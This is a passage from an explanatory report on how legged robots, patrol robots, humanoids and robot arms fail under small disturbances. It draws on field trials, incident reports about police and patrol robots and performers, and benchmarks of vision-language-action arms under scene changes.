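Industrial sites are more predictable than forests, and robots there often repeat the same route. Suo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop to Decide*, built an indoor course of this kind for a Go2. The robot had to follow a painted line, turn a corner in a corridor 55 centimetres wide, and climb over a stepped platform whose top was 50 centimetres long, shorter than the robot.

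The robot completed 18 of 20 runs, averaging 77 seconds each. In one failed run it found the painted line again too late, and in the other it drifted on the platform until the operator had to step in. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent. At 10 percent, a robot that made the round once an hour would need rescuing two or three times a day.

The platform shows how a delay can turn a reliable behaviour into an unreliable one. The robot detects that it has reached the top from the tilt of its body. If it reacts too late, it keeps walking and tips over the far edge. When the climbing program ran alone, it checked the tilt about 50 times a second, but with the rest of the navigation software on the same computer this fell to about 15. Suo and colleagues slowed the program on purpose to see how much this mattered. They compared continuous climbing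 with a version that paused to let the body settle before each decision:

| Checks per second | Went over the edge, climbing continuously | Went over the edge, pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 11 |
| 40 | 5 of 15 | not tested |
| 30 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 20 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 15 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

At 0.3 metres per second, the robot moves 0.6 centimetres between checks at the fastest checking rate and 2 centimetres at the slowest. That small difference was apparently enough to make a climb that had always worked fail about half the time. Testing the climbing program alone would not have revealed the problem.

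The exact numbers need some caution. The trials at 50 checks per second came from an earlier batch that may have used a different setting, and in the other trials the researchers made the detector react later than it did on the full course. At the slower rates, some robots stopped before they had fully reached the top, so they couldn't go over the edge, which helps explain why the failures don't rise steadily. The comparison between climbing continuously and pausing is much firmer, with 22 failures in 45 continuous climbs and 1 in 45 climbs with pauses.

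The corridor also left little room for error. When the robot turned on the spot, it touched a wall in 12 of 20 trials and failed in 6. When it turned 45 degrees, moved forward and then turned another 45, it completed all 20 trials faster and without touching a wall. Like the pause on the steps, this solution changed the task so that a small error no longer mattered, without requiring better balance.

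### Comparing the causes

No two of these records define failure in the same way, so adding up their numbers would be meaningless. They can still show which causes recur:

| Cause | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Operator mistakes | All of the top six teams at the 2015 DARPA finals |
| Software bugs or delays | Three teams at the DARPA finals; up to 9 of 15 continuous climbs in the trials by Suo and colleagues |
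| Errors in sensing or position | A fall after a 4 cm error in ground height at the DARPA finals; both failed runs on the inspection course |
| Logs, plants and soft ground | 69 entrapments in 1.7 km recorded by Kirdwichai and Tarapore; a bog and a fall in the trials by Mattamala and colleagues |
| Failure to find a route | Most of the 67 interventions in 4.1 km of forest mapping |
| Heat, batteries and broken parts | The DARPA finals and the 2025 half marathon |

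Push tests wouldn't have revealed the problems caused by a longer drill bit, less frequent tilt checks or a 4-centimetre error in ground height, though all three are small disturbances. A robot that withstands a hard shove may therefore still fail easily in ordinary work, and engineers may improve it more with better ground sensing or a simpler operator interface than with a stronger response to pushes.

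Other failures aren't caused by brittleness. An overheated motor or an empty battery stops a robot even on a flat road, and a log as high as a small robot's belly isn't a small disturbance for that robot. Finishing rates include both these failures and falls.

People changed batteries, replaced robots, lifted them off logs and took over when the software was stuck, all of which increased the distance a robot could cover. But operators also caused many of the failures in 2015. Without operators, a robot loses their help but also avoids their mistakes, so its failure rate under remote control doesn't predict its failure rate when it runs autonomously.

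The failure rate depends as much on the course as on the robot. Competition organizers choose a route that robots have some chance of finishing, while Kirdwichai and Tarapore chose ground where theirs would fail. A figure such as one failure per 62 metres therefore describes one robot, on one kind of ground, with one rule for when to intervene. It can guide a buyer whose site is similar, but it isn't a general failure rate for legged robots.

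Companies whose robots inspect or patrol the same sites every day could produce better estimates of failure rates, because the work would determine the route and the robots would cover far more than a few kilometres. The companies would have to count every fall, rescue and kilometre travelled, including kilometres where nothing went wrong. Even then, the figures would leave out sites where a customer had tried a robot and given up.

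## Incident reports: police robots, patrol robots and humanoids before crowds

Companies that run patrol robots rarely publish how far their machines travel and how often they fail. The public record consists mostly of single incidents, known from police emails, press statements and spectators' videos. These incidents show what goes wrong during police work and in front of crowds, but seldom how often.

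In some of these incidents, the robot fell, stopped or left its route. In others, it worked as programmed, but a child was standing within reach of its foot, or a bystander needed help it could not give. Brittleness can explain only the first kind of incident, and only if the disturbance was small.

### Spot in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts State Police were the first US police agency to use Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The bomb squad borrowed it from August to November 2019 and used it in tests and two real incidents. Spot's job was to carry a camera up to suspicious objects, or into places where an armed person might be hiding. WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog* (2019) revealed the loan, using records that the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts had obtained.

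Those records gave few details of how the robot performed. The news site OneZero later obtained 28 pages of emails about the 90-day trial, and Statt's *Boston Dynamics’ Spot isn’t quite the terrifying robot hunter* summarizes the problems they describe. Spot fell over "for no apparent reason" and had trouble with tall grass. During a live threat, it went into its "sit" mode when its operator told it to approach a suspicious briefcase. Gizmodo, citing the same emails, adds that Spot paced in place at a steep slope and toppled in one trial after "front leg panic", which Gizmodo doesn't explain. This may have been the fall "for no apparent reason" or a separate one.

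A brittle robot would seem to its operator to fall for no reason, because from a distance the operator could easily miss a slipping foot and couldn't see an error in the state estimator. But a fall caused by a broken part could look the same, and the operator could tell which it was only from the robot's own record of its joints and tilt. The trouble with grass is less surprising, since tall plants can hide the ground from a robot's cameras or catch its legs, as they did in the forest trials.

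Sitting down is harder to classify. A four-legged robot that sits is in no danger of falling, so this may have been a deliberate safety response to some fault. For a bomb squad facing a live threat, it was still a failure. The police said Spot eventually inspected the briefcase and sent back usable video, though the picture was poor.

They described the problems as "initial hiccups", and Boston Dynamics said the squad was using the robot in an early testing phase. Both had reasons to play the problems down, but later events partly support their accounts. Massachusetts police were still using Spot in 2024, when someone shot one of their robots during a standoff (Associated Press, 2024). More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams now use Spot, which has since gained a mode for slippery ground (Bloomberg, 2025). In one hostage rescue in Massachusetts, officers used Spot to corner a suspect before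 they fired tear gas, and John Ragosa, the trooper who operated it, said it "did its job".

This continued use shows that police find Spot worth having, but not that it seldom falls. A bomb squad's alternative may be to send a person, so it can tolerate a robot that sometimes needs a restart. The Massachusetts squad also had 18 other robots in 2017, most of them on tracks. Tracked robots can do some of the same work without having to balance.

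### Knightscope's patrol robots

The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, is an egg-shaped robot on wheels, about 1.5 metres tall. It patrols shopping centres, parks and stations with cameras and other sensors. Because it has no legs, balance isn't its main difficulty, and its failures show what else can go wrong on patrol.

One K5 accident is an unusually clear case of a small disturbance causing a complete loss of function. On 17 July 2017, a K5 patrolling a development in Washington, D.C., left its route and fell into a fountain. Knightscope examined video and data from the damaged robot and ran tests at the site for several days. It concluded that the wheels had skidded on loose brick and that the slip-detection software had missed the skid, so the drop-detection system didn't work. The company ruled out rain and foul play.

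Knightscope doesn't explain how the skid affected the detection of the drop. Wheeled robots commonly estimate distance travelled partly by counting wheel turns, so an undetected skid could have put the robot closer to the edge than its software calculated. The robot could also have kept sliding after its brakes came on. Loose paving is an ordinary hazard for a patrol robot, but the K5 stopped working completely. A reporter told Vice that he had seen the robot working normally about two hours earlier, which fits a fault that occurs only on certain patches of ground.

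The explanation comes from the manufacturer, Knightscope, but it is more credible than most because the company faulted its own software and described something other engineers could test. Knightscope also said it was adding a way to detect skids.

On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot weighing about 136 kg collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) gives conflicting accounts of the accident. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, knocked him down and kept moving, and it reportedly ran over his right foot. Knightscope, the robot's maker, said that the boy ran towards the robot, it veered left to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into it, and it stopped. The boy had a scraped leg and some swelling.

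Knightscope's statement says the robot's sensors registered no vibration and its motors didn't report the fault they would report on hitting an obstacle. This fits both accounts. The contact may have been very light, as the company's version implies, or a K5 may be able to roll over a small foot without any of its sensors registering it, which would be a serious defect.

The statement also gives the robots' total distance and running time, which incident reports rarely include. K5s had covered more than 25,000 miles in over 35,000 hours without a reported incident. If this was the first injury in 35,000 hours, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one in 6,300 hours to one in 1.4 million. That range assumes that people reported every injury. The boy's parents said a security guard had told them that the robot had hurt another child days earlier, and a second injury would double the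 estimated rate.

In 2019, a K5 in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, failed to help a bystander even though it was not malfunctioning. When a fight broke out beside a park, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot, which had "POLICE" written on its body, and repeatedly pressed its emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). The button was not yet connected to the police department, and calls went to Knightscope instead. Someone with Guebara dialled 911, and about 15 minutes later a woman left in an ambulance, bleeding from the head.

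The police chief said his department wasn't advertising the button because the connection wasn't ready. But no sign in the park explained what the robot could do, and its label and button were enough to make a bystander rely on it. Training the robot to withstand disturbances wouldn't have helped her. The robot also faced physical disturbances. Someone tipped it over soon after it arrived, and a cyclist later rode into it on purpose.

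The news organization Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Most of the cancellations involved Knightscope, which also had the most contracts.

A cancelled contract doesn't necessarily mean the robot failed. Salem, Oregon, stopped using another company's robots in a parking garage when it ran out of money for them. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial of a K5 in a park after less than 10 months, partly because the robot hadn't identified any crimes, though there may have been few to identify. A one-month test at San Antonio's airport in 2024 gives better evidence of technical trouble. The K5 there had difficulty scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and it didn't respond efficiently to door alarms. The airport decided against a one-year lease.

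### Two trials in New York

Small disturbances had little to do with why New York's police ended their trials of Spot and the K5. The department leased a Spot in 2020 and used it in only a few cases, including a hostage situation in the Bronx. It gave up the robot in 2021 after protests over its cost, its threat to civil liberties and its appearance, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021). In 2023 the city announced that the police would use the model again.

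The K5 patrolled the Times Square subway station from autumn 2023, but reports disagree on how long. AFP reports a little more than five months. Sommerfeldt, of the New York Daily News, reports a two-month trial, from early October to early December, after which the robot went into storage. A failure rate calculated from the longer period would include months when the robot was in storage.

AFP also lists frequent charging breaks, a need for human escorts and an inability to climb stairs. All three made the robot less useful, but none is an example of brittleness. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* reports that the police escorts were there partly to prevent vandalism, so the trial couldn't show how a K5 copes alone with a subway crowd.

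### Police robots on Chinese streets

Several Chinese cities have added robots to everyday policing. In June 2025, Chengdu sent out four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots to patrol with officers, and traffic robots started work in Hangzhou that December and in Wuhu the following month, according to Newsgd (2026).

On 1 May 2026, Hangzhou stationed 15 robots around West Lake, a tourist area, to help manage the holiday crowds. The Independent's *China deploys country’s first robot police squad* (2026) reports that people gathered on the streets and crossings to film them. The robots could therefore make the crowding worse even when they worked properly. A test on an empty road would not have revealed this effect, which may fade as people get used to the robots.

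These robots have wheels instead of legs, though reports often call them humanoids. The Hangzhou model, SUPCON Information's T2, is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kg and moves between pre-set positions at road junctions, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report. It uses cameras and radar to spot traffic violations and swings its arms in time with the lights. The robots work without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., though police can monitor and redirect them.

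The T2 works from fixed positions at paved junctions, so its conditions vary less and its job is easier than patrolling a crowd on foot. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still disrupt its sensors. SUPCON claims that the T2 recognizes violations with more than 95 percent accuracy and that the robots have issued over 170,000 warnings since May. If 5 percent of those were wrong, the robots issued about 8,500 mistaken warnings. Those would do little harm, but the same error rate would matter much more if a robot used force.

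SUPCON also says the robots helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 percent. Reuters couldn't verify any of the company's figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police didn't respond to its questions.

### Could a robot hold back a crowd?

There appears to be no public record of a robot physically holding back a real crowd. Fuxi, a humanoid from the Chinese state-owned arms company NORINCO, comes closest to being designed for it. Минфин's *Китай испытывает гуманоидных роботов для патрулирования и противодействия массовым беспорядкам* (2026), which relays a report by Japan's Kyodo News, describes Fuxi as able to push people with a shield and reproduce the movements of a police baton. Its developers trained it on data about how armed police act. NORINCO is still testing it and aims to eventually use it alongside officers.

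NORINCO's description of its humanoid robot Fuxi, in Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), emphasizes patrols, sentry duty and dangerous sites. An operator can control Fuxi remotely, and it copies the operator's movements in real time. Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) reports that at the same Beijing exhibition, NEXWISE showed a robot dog that fires a net from five to 10 metres away. Demonstrations like these show that the equipment exists, but not how it would work on people who resist.

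The pendulum model suggests that a biped would have difficulty pushing people back. When the robot pushes on a crowd, the crowd pushes back on it with equal force. NORINCO's control system is for humanoids of about 90 kg. Suppose such a robot has the same height and foot length as the example robot and stands with its body above the middle of its feet. A steady force of more than about 98 newtons on its shield, level with its centre of mass, would eventually topple it unless it moved. This is about the weight of a 10 kg object, and one person leaning on the shield could easily push harder.

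The robot could resist more by placing one foot behind the other or leaning into the shield. But if the people it was leaning on suddenly stepped back, it would start to fall towards them and have to step forward, so a person stepping away could be as dangerous a disturbance as a shove.

### Humanoids that fell on stage

Robots have fallen during simple stage routines, even though their makers can rehearse the movements and choose the floor, which should suit a robot that is precise but brittle. In November 2025, the Russian humanoid AIdol fell on stage in Moscow, and its developer blamed the lighting and calibration. Bright lights can interfere with cameras, but a calibration problem could mean almost any mismatch between the software and the robot, so the explanation is too vague to test.

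Iron, a humanoid from the Chinese car maker XPeng, fell during its first public appearance, at a Shenzhen shopping centre on 31 January 2026. It walked to the middle of the stage, turned to face the audience and lost its balance as it raised an arm, according to *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026). Staff ran to help, but the robot fell on its face. The host told the audience that robots, like people, must overcome setbacks, but this did not explain the fall.

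The weight of a raised arm probably wasn't enough to topple the robot. If the example robot moved a 3 kg arm 30 centimetres forward, its centre of mass would shift by less than 2 centimetres, well within its 10-centimetre margin. A fast swing would add a brief reaction force, but something else probably went wrong too, such as a poor estimate of the robot's tilt or a foot landing in the wrong place. The video doesn't show which.

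In another fall, the disturbance was visible. A humanoid dancing to "Billie Jean" in Shenzhen in May stumbled over a step, recovered and kept dancing, then fell in the same spot, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). Its balance controller had handled the first stumble, but the dance routine apparently didn't change to avoid the step, so the robot met it again. Better push recovery might have prevented the fall, but so might moving the dance half a metre away.

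Unitree's H2-X, a humanoid intended for security and emergency rescue, lost part of a leg while attempting a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026. Unitree had unveiled it the day before with a video of it kicking in a car door and flipping off a platform about four metres high. The company hadn't explained the accident when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) appeared three days later. It is unclear whether the bad landing broke the leg or the leg had already started to fail. A side flip also puts large forces on a leg even when nothing disturbs the robot, so the accident is weak evidence of brittleness.

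The malfunctions in Beijing in August 2026 are even harder to interpret. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid at the World Robot Conference that toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to restrain it and seemed to have trouble switching it off. Both NDTV and Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) mention a lost remote-control connection and reproduce social media posts about it, so they may be repeating the same unconfirmed claim. Neither article names or quotes the manufacturer.

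Even if the connection did fail, that wouldn't fully explain what happened. A humanoid normally balances using its onboard computer, so it should stay standing without a remote control. It could fall if the software responded to the lost signal by cutting the power or stopping a leg mid-step, but a robot without power wouldn't thrash. Perhaps its balance controller kept running after the fall, when the sensor readings were unlike any it was designed for. Nobody has published the data needed to check this.

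The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents publishes AI-generated summaries. One of them, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), covers several failures around a conference and the preparations for the World Humanoid Robot Games. Robots crashed into barriers, and one broke at the waist. The summary attributes these incidents to unspecified technical failures.

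### Humanoids that hit spectators

At a science museum in Xiangyang, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*. At a show in Shaanxi on 21 March 2026, another Unitree robot approached the audience while swinging its arms and struck a boy in the face as it spun, Mint reports.

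Neither account mentions a stumble, fall or broken part before the robot hit the child. Both robots apparently carried out their movements while a child was standing too close. Making them more robust wouldn't have prevented the injuries and might make such accidents worse, because a robot that withstands the impact of a kick can kick again.

A barrier would be a simpler protection. Software that stops the robot when someone comes within reach could also help, but it would have to react early. A child running at two metres per second covers a metre in half a second, and a robot on one leg in the middle of a kick can't always freeze safely.

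A robot was performing dance moves and kicks at a school sports day in Xinjiang when pupils ran onto the field to join in. Seconds later it tripped and fell, then kicked towards the children, according to NDTV's *Dancing Humanoid Robot Loses Control During Sports Day Event In China*. They stepped back, and a handler picked the robot up before it hurt anyone.

NDTV repeats a claim that the number of people confused the robot. That could only happen if its software responded to people, and NDTV offers no evidence that it did. The robot may have tripped and then continued its programmed kicks, which could look on video as if they were aimed at the children.

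In two other cases, the published accounts leave open whether the robot lost its balance. In one, on 3 February 2026, a humanoid and an elderly spectator collided in a Chengdu shopping centre and both fell, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* attributes the injury to a malfunction, but the robot could have stumbled into the spectator or walked normally into someone its software hadn't detected. Engineers would need to improve its balance if it stumbled, or its detection of people if it missed the spectator.

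At a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, a Unitree H1 lunged at a spectator who had held out a hand. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes this as an attack caused by a programming or sensor error. The summary omits another possibility, that the robot was taking a quick step to recover its balance, which would look like a lunge to anyone in front of it.

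### What incident reports can't show

We can't tell from these incidents how often humanoids fail, because nobody has published how many shows they give. Suppose a new video of a falling robot appears every 20 days. That would happen if robots gave 50 shows a day and fell in one out of 1,000, but also if they gave five shows a day and fell in one out of 100. The robots in the second case are ten times as likely to fall in any given show. An increase in such videos from one year to the next may mean only that robots are performing more often.

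Videos also overrepresent dramatic failures, because people film and share a robot that falls on its face but not one that waits ten minutes for an engineer to restart it. Falls behind factory barriers usually have no audience. The Massachusetts emails are more useful because their writers weren't trying to entertain anyone. Besides falls, they record a robot sitting down and, at another point, pacing in place, neither of which would attract many viewers. But nobody counted the hours in which Spot worked properly.

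The people who know most about an accident often have a stake in how it is explained. A manufacturer may prefer to blame the lighting or a child's unexpected movement, while an injured person may overestimate how much of the robot's behavior was deliberate. Spectators and reporters can suggest causes that nobody has investigated, as with the supposedly confused robot in Xinjiang.

Incident databases can make these problems worse by turning uncertain reports into tidy entries. The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) summarizes news about riot-control robots at the Beijing exhibition. The AI-generated reasoning below the summary describes a different event, in which a robot shop attendant reacted aggressively when someone pushed it. The reasoning describes this event as staged but still classifies it as an incident that caused harm. The OECD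 warns that the entries don't represent its official views. Anyone who counted entries without reading the original news stories could count a staged scene as a real injury.

To explain an accident, an investigator would need the robot's log of its tilt, joint forces, commands and software errors, matched to the video second by second. Knightscope used recovered data to work out why its robot fell into the fountain. No comparable analysis of the humanoid accidents appears to be public, so the cause of a fall usually remains unknown even when the video is clear.

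## Benchmarks of robot arms under small changes of scene

A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so if it succeeds in a familiar scene but fails after someone moves a camera, the fault must lie in how it perceives the scene or in what it has learned to do. Tests on arms can therefore show whether brittleness requires a body that can tip over. They also give more reliable numbers than videos of falling humanoids, because researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat a task hundreds of times.

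### How an arm learns from demonstrations

Many of these arms run vision-language-action models, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text. They then record demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through a task while a computer stores the camera images, the instruction and every movement. Training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the person's. In its simplest form, it minimizes this quantity:

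error = average over all recorded moments of (network's movement − person's movement)²

Imitation learning trains a robot arm to copy demonstrations. Its training formula does not measure whether the arm completes the task, whereas walking policies learn partly from their own falls in simulation.

The recordings cover only the positions that the person steered the arm through. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left, its camera shows a view slightly unlike any in the recordings. Its next movement is then likely to be less accurate and may take it further off course.

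Suppose a task takes 200 movements, and the network makes a wrong one once in every 1,000 in situations like those in its demonstrations. If it always recovers immediately, it spends an average of 0.2 movements per task off course. If it never recovers, because no demonstration shows how, the average rises to about 19. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average with immediate recovery but nearly quadruples the average without recovery, to about 71. After a change of scene, the arm may already be in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations when it makes its first movement.

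How errors add up may also depend on what the network outputs. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one test, the arm carried out its commands in a direction rotated by 2 to 25 degrees, as might happen with a badly calibrated camera. The model X-VLA, which outputs the pose the hand should reach, succeeded 96.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.6 percent without the rotation. The other eight models succeeded between 46 and 78 percent of the time with the rotation. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model with a fixed target can keep correcting the remaining error, while errors can accumulate in a model that outputs changes in position. The models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

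### LIBERO-Plus: changing one thing at a time

The LIBERO benchmark has 40 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the best models succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test repeats the training tasks, with shifts in the objects' positions too small to notice. A high score therefore measures performance only in conditions nearly identical to those in training.

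Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features of the scene, one at a time, and tested ten models. These are the success rates, in percent, for three that did well on the original tasks:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
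| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered the average success rate by 62 percentage points, changing the starting pose lowered it by 60, and changing the background lowered it by 23. Models with a second camera on the wrist performed better under changes in lighting, probably because that camera's close-up view changes less.

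Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large, such as moving the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubling its distance. Cui and colleagues give a better picture of small disturbances because they tested 11 changes to the robot's cameras, controls and mounting at five levels of severity. The mildest level included twisting the camera by 2 degrees and making the arm's movements 5 percent too large or too small. Average success across eight models fell from 93 percent to 91 percent at this level, then to 85, 77, 59 and 51 percent as the changes got larger. At the middle level, moving the camera alone cut success to 45 percent.

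On average, these arms lose performance gradually, unlike the pendulum, which recovers fully from one push and falls after a slightly harder one. But an average can hide sudden failures in single tasks. The mildest changes did little harm, so these results don't support the claim that any tiny change makes a learned model fail.

Two changes together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. If a new camera angle alone left an arm with 60 percent of its normal success rate and image noise alone left it with 80 percent, the two together would leave it with 48 percent, assuming independent effects. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs each, and the results were consistently worse than independence would predict. In the adversarial tests of walking robots, some combinations were also more dangerous than any single disturbance.

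### Have the models memorized their movements?

Zhou and colleagues argue that scores above 90 percent on the LIBERO benchmark largely reflect memorized movements. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that an arm had learned to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

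They then moved the target object further and further from its usual place. The success rates of two models, OpenVLA and π0, collapsed beyond 0.2 units. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. If the units are metres, as is usual in such simulators, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, which is a large shift on a tabletop, but the object was still in plain view.

Instructions often had little effect in the experiments by Fei and colleagues too. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without any instruction as with one. When the researchers changed the requested item from the usual alphabet soup to tomato sauce, models tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero. The scene alone had often been enough to identify the task in training, so the network could often learn what to do without using the words.

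*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) has the most direct test of memorized positions. The researchers moved the target nearby and put a different object in its old place. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 97 to 22 percent, and its gripper often touched only the wrong object. Adding an object of the same colour elsewhere in the scene lowered success only to 93 percent.

But these arms do use their cameras rather than simply replaying recordings. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell almost to zero. In *LIBERO-VPro*, hiding the target object from OpenVLA-OFT lowered its success only from 97 to 91 percent, but hiding the gripper and the points of contact lowered it to 16 percent. These results fit a model that has memorized roughly where to reach but relies on the cameras to guide the gripper.

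Newer papers report similar failures. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an arm picked up a bowl correctly, then set it down where the plate used to be. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its model typically reverts to the task it was trained on when instructed to do a different one.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

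The gap between scores on LIBERO-Plus and on the original tasks has narrowed from about 27 points to 10. In the original comparison, OpenVLA-OFT was the best model that hadn't trained on altered scenes, scoring 69.6 percent on the full benchmark and 97.1 percent on the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 and 98.2 percent for a model that trained only on the original demonstrations. That model scored 96.2 percent when the arm started in a different pose, one of the two changes that had lowered scores most in 2025.

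Other new models show a wider gap between success rates before and after the changes. For one of them, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.8 percent before and 80.0 percent after. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), rewording the instruction did not lower success, but moving the camera cut it to 9.8 percent.

For *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models themselves instead of relying on published scores. On the original tasks, the models scored almost the same, from 96.5 to 98.1 percent. On tasks altered in ways other than wording, they scored from 70.7 to 85.3 percent. The model that scored highest on the original tasks scored second-lowest on the altered ones. For robot arms, as for legged robots, good performance in nominal conditions is weak evidence of robustness.

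The same six models' scores fell to between 51 and 82 percent in one test that reworded the instructions. They averaged 13 points higher in another such test, so the result depends heavily on how the testers reword the instructions.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues measured about 70 percent for the model FastWAM, while *Robust-WAM* (2026) reports 49.7 percent. Since 2025, developers have also been able to test designs on LIBERO-Plus and keep those that do well, which could raise scores without making arms equally robust to other changes. The low scores on newer benchmarks are consistent with this. In *LIBERO-VPro*, for instance, none of the six models succeeded more than 35 percent of the time when one camera image was out of date.

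### Real arms

Tests on physical arms are much smaller, but they show some of the same weaknesses. *LIBERO-VPro* tested π0.5 on two tasks with a real arm, with ten attempts at each task under each condition. The model succeeded every time in the normal scene. With another object in the target's old place, it succeeded once in one task and never in the other. Ten attempts are enough to establish a drop this large, but not to measure it precisely.

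Delay reduced success in only one of the tasks. When images from the external camera arrived one planning cycle late, success at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere fell from ten out of ten to two out of ten. Success at a simpler task, moving a box, stayed at ten out of ten.

*OA-WAM* (2026) tested a more ordinary disturbance by shifting the external camera and turning it by 10 or 15 degrees. The paper's own model fell from 19 successes in 20 attempts to 15 on one task, and from 20 to 14 on another. The success rates of the two comparison models fell by 35 to 50 percentage points. Someone cleaning could easily knock a camera that far, so this test comes closer to measuring brittleness as defined here than most of the simulated tests do.

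### What the remedies achieve

Retraining on altered scenes helps most with the alterations it includes. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs they had collected in varied scenes. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but its score with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that a similar approach raised another model's score from 80.2 to 91.8 percent, and notes that the higher score reflects training on such scenes.

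Cui and colleagues later tested the model that Fei and colleagues had retrained. It did better than the standard OpenVLA-OFT when they moved or turned the camera, but not when they changed the strength, direction or timing of the arm's movements, changes that don't alter the camera image. Walking robots trained on pushes from the front and back were similarly limited when pushed from the side.

More varied training data seems to help more broadly. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on more diverse data than its earlier model, π0. In *Faster-WAM* (2026), π0 scores 53.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus and π0.5 scores 85.7 percent. With a new starting pose, the scores are 6.0 and 77.5 percent. The network design also changed, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. *StarVLA-α* (2026) compares versions of one model and finds that training on several benchmarks together can make it slightly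 more robust than training on one.

A model's design alone can greatly affect how well it handles small changes of scene. *Faster-WAM* describes a world-action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move. The model uses the same pretrained video network as FastWAM but puts more of its capacity into that network. It scored 78.3 percent on LIBERO-Plus, 26.8 points more than FastWAM, although the two did about equally well on the original tasks.

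The evidence that larger models are more robust is weaker. Of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, the largest, with 12.4 billion adjustable parameters, scored lowest on altered scenes, and one with 3.6 billion scored highest, but the models differ in much besides size. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between one model and a copy with 16 of its 18 language-processing blocks removed. Under green light, a real arm succeeded in 10 of 20 grasps with the full model and 7 of 20 with the reduced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

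Another remedy aims to make a model less sensitive to appearance. *PICA-WAM* (2026) tested it on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up things like a banana or a pen, with a new tabletop, some unfamiliar objects and coloured lights. Success rose from 33.1 to 67.5 percent over 160 attempts, but the robot still failed about one attempt in three.

To test deliberate interference, Wang, Han and colleagues designed a small coloured patch in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Placed in the camera's view, the patch cut success by up to 100 percent in simulated tasks. Such a patch is unlikely to appear by accident, so the result is weak evidence of how arms handle ordinary changes of scene.

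### The narrow-training objection

Most of these models received their final training on LIBERO's few dozen tasks, always seen from the same camera position. Any network might memorize positions under those conditions, so the results may show only that the final training was too narrow. The large improvement from π0 to π0.5 partly supports this objection.

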